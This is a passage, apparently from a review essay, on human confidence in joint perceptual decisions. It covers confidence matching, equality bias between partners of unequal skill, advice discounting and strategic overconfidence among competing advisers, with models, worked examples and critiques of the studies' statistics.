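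Participants had a reason to change their ratings. They expected £1 for every correct group decision on 16 randomly chosen trials, and the answer given with the most confidence became the group decision. Since the partners were equally accurate, the best strategy was to match each one's average confidence. During scanning, participants didn't see the partners' answers or the results, but every 20 trials they learned how often their own answer had become the group decision with each partner. Someone whose answer was nearly always chosen over the hesitant partner's could tell that she was sounding too sure.

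To estimate private confidence, Bang and colleagues used their model of each participant's ratings, which has roughly this form:

score = b₁ × strength of motion + b₂ × response time + partner term

A set of cut-offs turns the score into a rating from 1 to 6. The researchers fitted the model to the last part of the training session, then set the partner term to zero and used the model to predict the ratings in the scanner. The model gives a probability for each rating, and the average weighted by those probabilities is the estimate of private confidence. If the probabilities are 20 per cent for a 3, 50 per cent for a 4 and 30 per cent for a 5, the estimate is 4.1. If the participant says 5 to a confident partner, the extra 0.9 counts as a change in the report, apart from random variation.

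The model therefore separates private from stated confidence by definition. It counts any effect of the partner as a change in reporting, so it could not detect a change in private confidence, although the random order of the partners makes such a change unlikely.

The researchers had chosen three brain regions in advance. Earlier work had linked two of them, on the medial surface of the prefrontal cortex (where the halves of the brain face each other), to a private sense of confidence. It had linked the third, the lateral frontal pole, at the front and towards the side, to explicit confidence ratings. The table shows which aspects of the task were associated with activity in each region.

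| Region | Strength of motion | Very confident or very hesitant partner | Estimated private confidence | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perigenual anterior cingulate (medial) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate (medial) | No | Not quite (p = 0.06) | Yes | Yes |
| Lateral frontal pole | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The lateral frontal pole was more active when participants were paired with the most confident and the most hesitant partners, who required the largest adjustments to their ratings. It was also the only region whose pattern of activity reliably distinguished the 16 combinations of partner and motion strength. Its activity was more closely coupled with that of the dorsal anterior cingulate when the rating was further from the estimated private confidence, especially when participants understated their confidence. Bang and colleagues conclude that the frontal pole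 helps convert private confidence into a report that suits the partner.

The researchers describe this as a division between medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, but the division is incomplete. Activity in one of the medial regions followed the actual ratings, and activity in the lateral region also followed the estimate of private confidence. Scans of this kind show that activity accompanies a task, not that the task depends on it. The researchers acknowledge that the frontal pole might be tracking the scale rather than the partner, since each partner required a different way of using the scale. Four arbitrary scales with no partners might have produced the same activity.

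Activity in the perigenual anterior cingulate is the most direct evidence on whether private confidence moved. It rose with the strength of the motion but not reliably with the partner's confidence, as we would expect if private confidence stayed the same. However, the published estimates are 0.44 for a step in motion strength and 0.25 for a step in the partner's confidence, and the 95 per cent interval for the second runs from about −0.16 to 0.66. The partner's confidence could therefore have had no effect on this region, or as large an effect as motion strength.

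### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*. They found signs that private confidence changed with the partner, even though their experiments, like the joint sessions of Friedemann and colleagues, gave feedback on every trial and used the highest-confidence rule.

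Twelve people took part in the first study and 15 in a preregistered replication. Each did around 4,000 practice trials, far more than is usual in research on social influence. They then judged moving dots, first alone and later with simulated partners, who changed after every 200 trials. Participants gave both their answer and their confidence, from 1 to 6, with a single click on a line.

Participants rated their own confidence higher with a confident partner than with a hesitant one, by about 1.4 steps in the first study and 0.5 in the second. They also began to respond sooner, by about 30 milliseconds in the first study and 36 in the second, while their accuracy did not detectably change. Their pupils were smaller between trials, which Esmaily and colleagues interpret as a sign of less uncertainty. The researchers argue that participants' pupils would not have changed if they had merely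 imitated the partner or felt obliged to agree.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. While someone is deciding, a voltage over the back of the head rises, and it rises faster when the evidence is stronger. In the second study, it also rose faster when participants had a confident partner (p = 0.017). In the first study, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.15).

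The pupil results need some caution. The statistical model allowed average pupil size to differ between participants, but it assumed that a partner affected everyone's pupils equally. With thousands of trials from only 11 or 15 people, such a model can give a very small p-value for an effect that comes mainly from a few of them. The p-values were below 0.01 in both studies, but they rose to 0.20 and 0.06 when the researchers let the partner's effect vary with the strength of the motion. This version probably estimates the partner's effect for dots with no overall motion, so it does not directly check the original result, but it does show that the result depends on how the analysis is set up.

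### A model in which the partner changes the decision

Esmaily and colleagues explain their findings with an attractor model, a simulated network that tends to settle into one of a few stable states. It has two groups of nerve cells, one for leftward motion and one for rightward. Each group receives noisy evidence for its own direction, reinforces its own activity and suppresses the other group. The first group to reach a threshold of activity determines the choice. Confidence depends on the gap in activity between the winning and losing groups, added up over the half-second the dots are visible.

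The model represents the partner as an extra input, equal for both groups, that is larger when the partner stated more confidence on the previous trial. A larger input makes the winning group reach the threshold sooner and widens the gap between the groups, so the simulated person responds faster and is more confident. Accuracy hardly changes, because the extra input favours neither direction.

The researchers compared this model with three others, in which a confident partner either lowered the threshold, shortened the part of the response time not spent deciding, or amplified the incoming evidence. The model with the extra input fitted the data from the second study best.

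However, all four models convert the gap between the groups into a rating in the same way whoever the partner is, so the partner can't change f in the formula s = f(p, c). A participant who felt as sure as before but used higher numbers would not fit any of them. In Bang and colleagues' model, the partner can change f but not p. Since only one of the two can vary in each model, any effect of the partner has to appear there, and none of the models can settle whether p or f moved.

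Esmaily and colleagues also connected two copies of their network, one confident and one hesitant, so that each received the other's confidence as extra input. The two levels of confidence converged. The researchers describe this as happening without any fine-tuning, but the connection strengths they chose pushed the two together. They set the strength to 0.005 for the hesitant copy and −0.0008 for the confident one, so input from the other copy raised the hesitant copy's activity and slightly lowered the confident copy's. If both strengths had been positive, both copies would have become more confident than they were alone, which is closer to the escalation that Mahmoodi and colleagues found in pairs who talked.

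### Why similar conditions gave different answers

The account of Friedemann and colleagues doesn't predict the results of Esmaily and colleagues. If private confidence changes only when people lack feedback, it should have stayed the same in Esmaily's participants, who continued to get feedback. After thousands of practice trials, they must also have known the task well, so they had very little to learn about its difficulty from a partner's confidence.

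The difference may lie in the measures. Pupils also widen with mental effort, and it may take effort to sound less sure than you are. Bang and colleagues found that coupling between the frontal pole and the dorsal anterior cingulate was strongest when people understated their confidence. If Esmaily's participants had to hold back with a hesitant partner, their pupils could have been larger even if they felt just as sure. Participants also gave their answer and their confidence with the same click, so their responses could have been faster because someone who has already decided to sound confident may start to move the mouse sooner. The scalp recordings are harder to explain this way, since they were made while the dots were on the screen, but they showed a significant effect in only one of the two studies.

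Private confidence may also have changed in Esmaily's experiments for a reason unrelated to learning about the task. A confident partner might make people more alert or more eager to respond, so that they feel surer without having drawn any conclusion. The attractor model describes something like this, because the partner's confidence affects the decision directly and doesn't serve as evidence about difficulty. This would be neither informational nor normative influence as Friedemann and colleagues define them. It would also fit their finding that participants' confidence moved even though they rated the confident partner as no more accurate. Alternatively, people who state high confidence for 200 trials may begin to believe it.

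Both sets of results could also be right if private confidence moved a little and stated confidence moved a lot. The comparison of trials with equal ratings shows only that ratings in the joint sessions moved further than private confidence did, and the samples in both papers were small enough to miss a small private change. The main problem with this explanation is that requests for evidence in the joint sessions moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one it predicts, although not significantly.

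Researchers could test these explanations by measuring pupil size and requests for evidence in the same people, while changing each person's partner at random from trial to trial. If pupil size varies with the partner but requests for evidence do not, effort is the more likely explanation. If both vary, private confidence has probably changed.

### Confidence after the partner has gone

Another approach is to take the partner away, because someone who changed their ratings only to suit a partner has no reason to keep doing so alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *As Confidence Aligns* with 270 people and an AI system that stated its confidence in each prediction. Participants predicted people's incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with the AI, then another 40 alone. Their confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and remained closer to it afterwards. Li and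 colleagues cite earlier experiments in which matching with human partners also outlasted the interaction. Bang's participants believed their partner was human, but Li's results show that people's confidence can move towards a partner's without that belief.

Li and colleagues also varied feedback separately from how decisions were made. Some participants learned immediately whether they were right and others didn't, and in both groups the AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or a decision-maker under human supervision. People's confidence moved less towards the AI's when they had feedback, which supports the idea that people rely on a partner's confidence partly because they don't know how well they are doing. This design also avoids a problem in the experiments of Friedemann and colleagues, where feedback, decision rule and payment all changed together.

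Yet in Bang's experiments with pairs, as Blanchard and colleagues summarise them, matching was stronger when people had feedback. Feedback may have two opposite effects. People who learn from it how accurate they are have less to learn from a partner's confidence. But under the highest-confidence rule, they can also see when their answers win too often or too rarely, and adjust the confidence they report. The larger shifts in the joint sessions of Friedemann and colleagues would fit this second effect, although the difference from the no-feedback sessions was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.07 and 0.14).

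People's stated confidence may stay closer to the AI's after the AI has gone even if their private confidence hasn't changed. After 40 cases with a partner that often gives "90 per cent", they may keep using that part of the scale out of habit. Requests for evidence in the final stage would help to distinguish habit from a real change, because people would ask less often if they had become surer, but not if only their use of the scale had changed.

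## Equal weight for partners of unequal skill

Two partners who use the same words for the same level of confidence still have to decide whose answer counts for more. If a senior doctor and a trainee disagree and both say "sure", the senior doctor is more likely to be right, so treating their answers as equal makes the pair less accurate. Pairs in laboratory experiments show this equality bias, with the better partner giving too much weight to the other's opinion and the worse partner giving too little.

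### What pairs gain by talking

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) used the same striped-patch task as Bang. Each partner first chose a display alone. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer, and then both learned which display was correct.

The researchers varied the contrast and plotted how often each person chose the second display. Someone who sees the target well switches sharply from one answer to the other as the contrast changes, so their curve is steep. Papers call this steepness sensitivity, but "skill" is a less confusing name because the steepness measures how well a person sees the target, not how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

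In the first experiment, the weaker partner in each of the 15 pairs had more than half of the stronger partner's skill, and the pairs did better than their stronger member. In another 14 pairs, partners could tell each other only which display they had chosen, and then one of them, picked at random, gave the joint answer. These pairs did no better than their stronger member, although they had feedback after every trial. Another 11 pairs could talk but had no feedback, and still beat their stronger member. Talking was therefore more useful than knowing the results, presumably because it let partners say how sure they were.

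The pairs who exchanged only their answers still did better than we would expect if they had settled disagreements by coin toss. They could have done this without working out who was better, because the person giving the joint answer knew how sure she was. She could keep her answer when she had seen the target clearly and defer to her partner when she was guessing.

Pairs can also outperform individuals in other visual tasks. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion*, a study of change detection, individuals noticed 53 per cent of the changes and the 22 pairs noticed 70 per cent. Both had false alarms on about 1 per cent of trials.

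Bahrami and colleagues then made some partners unequal by secretly adding visual noise to their displays. On each trial, they chose at random whether to add it for one partner, both or neither. Pairs did better than their stronger member when both or neither had the noise, but not reliably when only one did. When the weaker partner had less than 40 per cent of the other's skill, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone.

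### Why the limit is 41 per cent

A model of what partners tell each other predicts this limit. As in Bang's model, each person has an impression x of the true difference in contrast d, blurred by noise with a standard deviation σ. Skill s is 1/σ, apart from a constant that cancels out. Bahrami and colleagues assume that people's confidence depends on the size of the impression relative to their own noise:

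z = x/σ

The sign of z shows which display the person chose, and its size shows how sure they are. Following the more confident partner is then the same as adding the two values of z and taking the sign of the total, because the larger one always wins. The total has an average of d(s₁ + s₂). Its standard deviation is √2, because it contains two independent sources of noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the pair's skill:

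s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

If s₁ is the stronger partner's skill, the pair beats that partner only when (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is greater than s₁. Rearranging gives

s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

The table compares this rule with the three alternatives that Bahrami and colleagues considered.

| How the pair decides | Pair's skill | Partners with 1.0 and 0.8 | Partners with 1.0 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin after a disagreement | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
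| Always follows the stronger partner | s₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Follows the more confident partner | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Combines both impressions, allowing for each partner's noise | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

The third rule fitted the experiments best. The researchers divided each pair's skill by the stronger partner's skill and plotted the result against the ratio of the partners' skills. The best-fitting line had an intercept of 0.74 and a slope of 0.6, while the formula predicts about 0.71 for both. The fitted line reaches the break-even point at a ratio of about 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41.

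Partners could also reach the skill in the last row by multiplying each z by that partner's skill before adding them. Compared with this method, equal weighting barely lowers the pair's skill when the partners' skills are 1.0 and 0.8, but lowers it by 12 per cent when they are 1.0 and 0.3. At a contrast where the stronger partner in the second pair is right 84 per cent of the time alone, the pair would be right 82 per cent of the time with equal weights and 85 per cent with the best ones.

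This is consistent with the earlier point that the highest-confidence rule picks the better answer when everyone is honest and calibrated, because z isn't a calibrated probability. Suppose the true difference is always one unit, in either direction. If both partners have an impression twice as large as their own noise, they both have a z of 2 and sound equally sure. But the partner with a skill of 1.0 is 98 per cent likely to be right, while the partner with a skill of 0.3 is only 77 per cent likely to be right. If they stated those percentages instead, the pair could safely follow the higher figure, because the percentages already reflect the difference in skill.

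Participants in the noise experiment had little chance of finding the right weights because the noise moved between partners without warning. But *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes a version in which the same person always received the noise, and the pairs still lost their advantage. It also reports that unequal pairs avoided the loss when they shared confidence through a non-verbal scale, although equal partners then gained less than they did by talking. It is unclear how much the scale matters, because Bang found no significant difference on his main measures between pairs who only exchanged ratings and pairs who could also talk.

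### Questions on which the surer partner is usually wrong

All of this assumes that people are more likely to be right when they feel surer. On some questions, the opposite is true. Suppose 70 per cent of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and are 80 per cent sure, while the 30 per cent who correctly choose Canberra are only 60 per cent sure. If we pair people at random, both will choose Canberra in 9 per cent of pairs and both will choose Sydney in 49 per cent. The other 42 per cent will disagree at first, then settle on Sydney because the partner who chose it is more confident. Pairs will be right 9 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for individuals.

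Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Koriat (2012 and later) that found this reversal. Partners kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, so they did worse together than alone. This can happen even when partners are equally skilled, so changing the weight they give each other wouldn't solve the problem. Tossing a coin to choose between their answers would bring them back to 30 per cent, but people who feel sure about Sydney have no reason to suspect that their confidence is misleading on this question.

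### Measuring the weight on a partner's opinion

Where confidence is informative, the best weights for two partners' opinions depend on their relative skill. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) tested how close people come to these weights. The first experiment, described in detail with the others in Bang's thesis, involved 94 male students in pairs, 30 of them in Denmark, 30 in Iran and 34 in China. They did 256 trials of the task from the study of confidence escalation, in which one partner, picked at random, gives the joint answer after a disagreement. Partners couldn't talk, but they saw each other's confidence ratings and learned after every trial who had been right.

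The researchers chose the three countries partly because people there differ in how much they trust others. In a survey Bang cites, 71 per cent of respondents in Norway and Sweden agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with 52 per cent in China and 11 per cent in Iran. Even so, the results did not differ significantly between countries.

When stronger partners gave the joint answer, they adopted the other person's choice in 41 per cent of disagreements, while weaker partners did so in 50 per cent. According to *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2015), the best rate for stronger partners would have been about 30 per cent. The best rate for weaker partners should then be about 70 per cent, because chance decided who gave the joint answer, and that did not affect which answer was better supported.

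These rates alone don't show how people weighed the opinions, since a partner who is nearly always sure deserves to win more often than one who is usually guessing. The researchers therefore fitted a model of each joint decision:

D = p(self) × r(self) + γ × p(other) × r(other)

Here r is a person's confidence rating, negative if they chose the first display and positive if they chose the second, and p is the estimated probability that the person is right. This estimate starts at 50 per cent and rises or falls as results come in, faster if the person's performance has been unstable. The model chooses the first display if D is negative and the second if D is positive. The weight γ measures the partner's influence beyond what their record and confidence give them.

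Suppose the senior doctor has a p of 0.8 and chooses the first display with a confidence of 3. The trainee has a p of 0.6 and chooses the second with a confidence of 5. If the senior doctor is giving the joint answer, D = −2.4 + 3γ. When γ is 1, D is 0.6 and she adopts his answer. When γ is 0.7, D is −0.3 and she keeps her own.

For each participant, the researchers found the γ that best reproduced his joint decisions and the γ that would have made those decisions most accurate. With the best-fitting values, the model correctly predicted 83 per cent of joint decisions. Stronger partners gave the other person too much weight, and weaker partners gave too little. As a result, joint decisions were less accurate when the weaker partner made them.

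Even though the formula takes account of each person's accuracy, a γ of 1 can give a partner's opinion the wrong weight. Someone who always guesses is right half of the time, so their p is about 0.5 and their confidence counts for more than half as much as that of a partner who is right 80 per cent of the time, when it should count for nothing. The stronger partner should therefore use a lower γ than the weaker one. Using a γ near 1 whatever the partner's skill produces equality bias.

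Participants took some account of skill, since stronger partners followed the other person less often than weaker ones did (p = 0.02). Weaker partners also varied widely in how often they deferred, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If their rates followed a bell curve, about one in six would have deferred at least 70 per cent of the time. In another experiment, Bang found that pairs more often adopted the answer of the partner whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People notice that some partners' confidence is more reliable than others', but they don't adjust enough for the difference.

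### Feedback, larger gaps and money

Part of the bias could be a statistical artefact, such as regression to the mean, which Bang discusses. In 256 trials, some people look like the stronger partner because they were lucky. The best γ is calculated from those same trials, luck included, so it may be more extreme than the weight they should have used. Someone who used the right weight could then appear biased towards equality.

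The number of relevant trials is also fairly small. If the partners are right 75 and 65 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 109 of the 256 trials, and each will give the joint answer on about 54. The researchers also chose the best γ after seeing all the results, while participants had to decide as they went along.

Three further experiments with male students tested other explanations.

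| Change to the task | Pairs | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Partners saw a running score of their own and each other's accuracy | 11 in Iran | They couldn't remember who was doing better |
| The weaker partner secretly received visual noise | 13 in Denmark, 10 in Iran | The difference in skill was too small or due to chance |
| Partners placed bets instead of rating their confidence | 17 in the UK | They had no incentive to make accurate joint decisions |

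Equality bias appeared in all three. The second experiment also makes it less plausible that regression to the mean fully explains the bias, because the noise created a real difference in skill. The researchers identified the weaker partner in a separate session, before adding the noise, so luck in the main session couldn't affect who counted as weaker.

In the betting experiment, each person bet between £0.20 and £1 on his own answer, and whoever gave the joint answer also placed a bet on behalf of both. Participants received their total winnings from five randomly chosen trials, which averaged £2.50, so they had only a weak financial reason to follow the better partner. Bets are also an imperfect measure of confidence. Someone who only wanted to maximize his average winnings should have bet £1 whenever he thought his answer was probably right, so smaller bets partly reflect caution.

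Equal weighting makes a pair much less accurate only when the partners differ greatly in skill. If one partner has half the other's skill, the earlier model gives the pair 1.06 times the stronger partner's skill with equal weights and 1.12 times with the best weights. If the stronger partner alone would be right 84 per cent of the time, the pair would be right about 86 per cent of the time with equal weights and 87 per cent with the best weights.

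*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* reports a partial replication in two age groups. Participants chose their own answer 49 per cent of the time in the younger group and 47 per cent in the older one. The weaker partner had on average 70 per cent of the stronger one's skill in the younger pairs and 76 per cent in the older pairs. For these ratios, the confidence-sharing formula predicts gains over the stronger member's skill of 20 per cent for the younger pairs and 24 per cent for the older ones. The actual gains were 13 and 25 per cent. Near-equal weighting evidently did these pairs little harm, but their skills were fairly similar, so the results are weak evidence about pairs with a large difference in skill.

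Bahrami, quoted by Medical Xpress, applies the finding to people who live together and give each other's views equal weight when choosing utility suppliers, although one may understand money much better. This goes well beyond what the experiments tested. Housemates have years to learn who is good at what, and they can ask each other for reasons. But they may also care more than laboratory partners about keeping the peace, which would make the bias worse.

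### Why give a weaker partner an equal say?

The running score makes it unlikely that people didn't know who was better. They might still have dismissed the score as luck, or failed to work out how a difference of, say, eight points should affect a particular disagreement. Bang cites research in which people of low and high ability alike think they are about as good as everyone else. Those beliefs would push both partners towards equal weights, and a running score might not be enough to change them.

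Bang and Frith suggest that partners want to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for the outcome. Either motive would explain why a stronger partner gives way too often, since she avoids a series of awkward refusals and doesn't have to take all the blame if the joint answer is wrong. But these motives don't easily explain the weaker partner's behaviour. Deferring more often would help him avoid conflict and reduce his responsibility for mistakes, yet he insists on his own answer in half of the disagreements, when about 30 per cent would be best.

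Bahrami suggested to Medical Xpress that people fear social exclusion. This explains the weaker partner's behavior better than the stronger partner's, because the weaker partner would have almost no part in the task if he always deferred. The stronger partner may give way to keep the weaker partner from being excluded.

Reciprocity alone could explain how both partners behave. If each partner tries to follow the other about as often as the other follows them, their rates of following will move closer together whatever their skills. Someone whose answer has just been adopted should then be more likely to adopt their partner's answer in the next disagreement. A trial-by-trial analysis could test this, but it would have to control for whether the partner had just been right, since that is a reason to trust them more anyway.

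The three control experiments don't rule out any of these social motives. Partners always knew who had given the joint answer and whether that person had followed them, so people could still give way to please their partner or avoid offending them. The bets added only pennies to the cost of being polite.

Equal weighting may also just be easier, because it saves people from keeping track of two records and working out how much the difference should matter. Research on advice provides evidence that people can know who is better and still fail to use that knowledge.

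### Advisers whom people underrate

In studies of advice, people usually give an estimate, see someone else's and then revise their own. They tend to revise too little, even when the adviser is better at the task. Psychologists call this egocentric advice discounting, and it seems to contradict the idea that people give others' opinions the same weight as their own.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, studied how people use advice in two experiments with 89 participants in total. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving by clicking on a circle, and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers and gave a final answer. One adviser was 20 points more accurate than the participant, another was 20 points less accurate, and two differed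 only in how confident they sounded. Two others had the participant's average accuracy and confidence, but one tended to be more confident when it was right, and the other's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. The seventh matched the participant on all of these measures.

The researchers measured the adviser's influence as the distance a participant moved towards the advice, divided by the distance between their two answers. If the answers were 40 degrees apart and the participant moved 10 degrees, the influence was 0.25. They also calculated the best possible final answer on each trial from everything the participant could have known.

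People relied more on good advisers than on poor ones, and usually improved their answers. But they gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser's general ability to particular decisions. These errors hurt them most when the adviser was better. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants about both their own characteristics and the adviser's, and the errors persisted.

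Much of the conflict between equality bias and egocentric discounting disappears once we consider which partner is more skilled. In *Context of advice*, a chapter of his thesis, Jaquiery points out that equal weighting is right only if the advice is exactly as reliable as the person's own estimate. Someone who gives an expert's opinion the same weight as their own is therefore already discounting it. The weaker partner in a pair is in the same position. They follow the stronger partner in only 50 per cent of disagreements when about 70 per cent would be best, which shows both equality bias and egocentric discounting.

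The two accounts make different predictions only for the stronger partner. Egocentric discounting predicts that stronger partners will give the weaker partner's opinion too little weight, but Mahmoodi and colleagues found that they gave it too much.

The form of the decision explains some of this difference. Zonca's participants could move any distance towards the advice, while partners in a visual task had to adopt one answer or the other. Suppose both partners use each of five confidence levels equally often, and the more skilled one follows whoever is more confident but keeps her own answer in a tie. Of the 25 combinations, each partner is more confident in 10 and they tie in 5, so she follows him 40 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 41 per cent that Mahmoodi and colleagues found. She can slightly prefer her own opinion and still give his far too much weight if her greater skill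 justifies a much stronger preference.

Social motives may explain the rest. A participant who ignores an artificial adviser can't hurt its feelings, and the final answer affects nobody else. In a pair, the decision counts for both people, and the roles may be reversed on the next trial. These conditions would give the stronger partner a reason to listen more than she should. But people also failed to make full use of artificial advisers' known ability, so part of the bias can arise without social motives. A more direct test would be to give the stronger partner the same sequence of weak answers twice, once from a person and once from a program, and see whether she defers more often to the person.

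### Weighing an opinion and sounding sure

Equality bias is about weighing opinions and confidence matching is about expressing them, but each can produce what looks like the other.

When the senior doctor and the trainee state their true chances of being right, they can safely give the two figures equal weight. Once they have matched their language, each prevails equally often, and following whoever sounds surer makes them less accurate. They still weigh stated confidence as they did before, but equal weights are now wrong because their statements have changed. To an observer, the doctor would seem to overrate the trainee's opinion.

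Mahmoodi and colleagues' measure is open to this problem because it applies γ to stated ratings. Partners saw each other's ratings on every trial, so they could have come to match them during the session. If the stronger partner lowered her ratings to match the weaker partner's, she would have had to give his ratings a lower γ to compensate. Part of the bias may come from not correcting for this matching.

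The reverse can happen in experiments where a computer enforces the highest-confidence rule, because participants can't directly decide how much weight to give a partner. A doctor who thinks her answers win too often, and wants the trainee to have an equal say, can only achieve this by stating less confidence. The trainee can get a larger say only by stating more. Their average confidence will converge, and a researcher will record confidence matching, although the pair wanted equal influence.

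A wish for equal influence can't explain all matching, however, because Pescetelli and Yeung, and Blanchard and colleagues, also found matching when people made no joint decision.

Researchers could isolate equality bias by recording the answers and confidence ratings of people working alone, then asking an outsider to choose between two people's answers whenever they disagree. The two people couldn't have matched each other's confidence, and the outsider would have no partner to please and no opinion of her own to defend. If she saw how accurate each person had been and still gave the less accurate one too much weight, the bias would come from how she combined their opinions.

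## Advisers who compete for a client

Partners who share a task both want the joint answer to be right, even when they give a weaker opinion too much weight. Advisers who compete for a client want influence, which each gains only when the other loses it. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) describes a similar pressure on professional forecasters, because the most accurate one gets most of the public's attention. A bold forecast is less likely to be the most accurate, but if it is, the forecaster doesn't have to share the credit.

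In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of competition into a game in which they controlled the evidence each adviser saw.

### One trial of the game

A client wants to find a coin, which is in either a black urn or a white one. The client has no evidence about where it is but can follow one of two advisers who do have evidence. At the start of the trial, the client chooses an adviser, and both advisers see the choice. The advisers then look for half a second at a grid of black and white squares. The share of black squares is the probability that the coin is in the black urn.

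Each adviser recommends an urn and states a confidence from 1 to 5, so the ten possible answers run from "certainly in the black urn" to "certainly in the white urn". Everyone sees both answers. The client opens the urn that the chosen adviser recommended, everyone learns where the coin was, and the client chooses an adviser for the next trial.

Advice deviance is the confidence an adviser states minus the confidence the grid supports. A grid split almost evenly supports a confidence of 1, and a grid of nearly one colour supports a 5. If 75 of 100 squares are black, an adviser who says "3 black" has a deviance of about zero. Saying "4 black" would make it about +1, and "2 black" about −1.

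### Two predictions about an ignored adviser

*Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (Bayarri and DeGroot, 1989) analyses experts who report probabilities to a decision-maker. The decision-maker gives each expert a weight and updates the weights once the outcome is known. An expert who wants as much weight as possible should not always report honestly, and the paper identifies the only ways of valuing weight under which honesty is always best. Hertz and colleagues draw on this work to predict that an ignored adviser should exaggerate and a chosen adviser should be cautious, which they call the competitive strategy.

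The program that played the client in most of their experiments shows why the strategy can work. It divides ten points of weight between the advisers and follows whoever has more. After each trial, it gives each adviser a score v, which is 5 plus the stated confidence if the advice was right and 6 minus the confidence if it was wrong. (The paper's wording ties the score to the colour of the urn, but the rule makes sense only if it depends on whether the advice was right.) The new weight is

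new w = 10 × w × v² / (w × v² + w′ × v′²)

where w′ and v′ are the rival's weight and score. Suppose the ignored adviser has a weight of 4 and the rival has 6. The grid is 75 per cent black, and the rival honestly says "3 black".

| Ignored adviser says | New weight if the coin is in the black urn | New weight if it is in the white urn | Chance of winning the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 black (honest) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
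| 4 black | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0% |
| 5 black | 5.1 | 0.7 | 75% |
| 5 white | 0.1 | 8.8 | 25% |

If the ignored adviser answers honestly, she stays ignored, because two identical answers leave the weights unchanged. Exaggerating by two steps gives her a 75 per cent chance of overtaking the rival. If the other adviser says "3 black", the adviser with a weight of 6 is certain to keep the client by saying the same, but would lose the client a quarter of the time by saying "5 black". How much caution helps her depends on what she expects the other adviser to say.

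An adviser who is far behind, with a weight of 2 against 8, stays behind even if she says "5 black" and is right. She can overtake her rival only if she recommends the white urn, against the evidence, and it turns out to be correct. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) solved a similar game for two advisers who care only about being chosen, and found the same pattern (*Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*). In their main example, the chosen adviser has 80 per cent of the weight and one round of influence remains. The chosen adviser should stay as close to 50 per cent as the rules allow, while the ignored adviser should claim certainty, more often than not for the less likely colour. If black has a probability of 0.6, the ignored adviser wins the client 24 per cent of the time.

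Kurvers and colleagues then tested a milder version of this strategy in seven studies, with 802 participants playing the client. One programmed adviser was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when it was ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the wrong colour with medium confidence. This adviser won more influence than the honest one, although its advice was no more likely to be right.

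Social rank theory leads to the opposite prediction. In this theory, people who see themselves as low in a group's ranking behave submissively, for example by avoiding eye contact, because they fear exclusion. An ignored adviser would then sound less sure, and a chosen one would feel safe enough to exaggerate. Hertz and colleagues call this the defensive strategy. In the same theory, people judge their rank by comparing themselves with rivals, so an adviser's confidence should depend on who has been giving better advice.

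### What advisers did

Hertz and colleagues ran the game with four groups.

| Group | Advisers | Trials | Client and rival | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 58 | 130 | Programs | Fixed, plus a bonus if the client chose them on more than 100 trials |
| Laboratory | 29 | 280 | Programs that participants took for people | Fixed |
| Brain scanner | 32 | 240 | Programs that participants took for people | Fixed |
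| Live triads | 32, in 16 triads | 130 | People | Fixed |

Advisers in the first three groups generally overstated their confidence, by a very large margin relative to the differences between people (d = 1.56). They overstated it more when the client had ignored them than when the client had chosen them, as the competitive strategy predicts, but this effect was small (d = 0.28, p = 0.002).

In the researchers' model of the ratings, the general overstatement was 0.67, apparently in steps of the confidence scale, and the effect of the client's choice was about −0.07. Ignored and chosen advisers differed by about 0.07 or 0.14 of a step, depending on how the model codes the choice. So most of the overstatement was present whether the client chose or ignored the adviser.

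For 38 of the 119 advisers, about a third, the estimated effect of the client's choice had the opposite sign, as the defensive strategy predicts. Many of the 38 could have the opposite sign by chance, so this is not good evidence that a third of people are defensive advisers. If someone's ratings vary by about one step from trial to trial, the difference between their average ratings on 65 ignored and 65 chosen trials has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than the average effect.

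Some of the variation is probably real, though. Six months later, 69 participants filled in a questionnaire about fear of negative evaluation, and those who scored higher tended to have been more defensive (r = 0.25, p = 0.036). That correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in defensiveness.

### Who deserves to be heard?

An adviser whom the client ignores may have been giving worse advice than the rival, or better. To separate these cases, Hertz and colleagues estimated each adviser's sense of her relative merit. They count the value of a piece of advice as its stated confidence if it was right and minus that confidence if it was wrong. After each trial

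new merit = old merit + γ × (own value − rival's value − old merit)

where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The table works through three trials with a γ of 0.3 and a starting merit of zero.

| Trial | Adviser | Rival | Coin | Own value − rival's value | New merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 black | 3 black | Black | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
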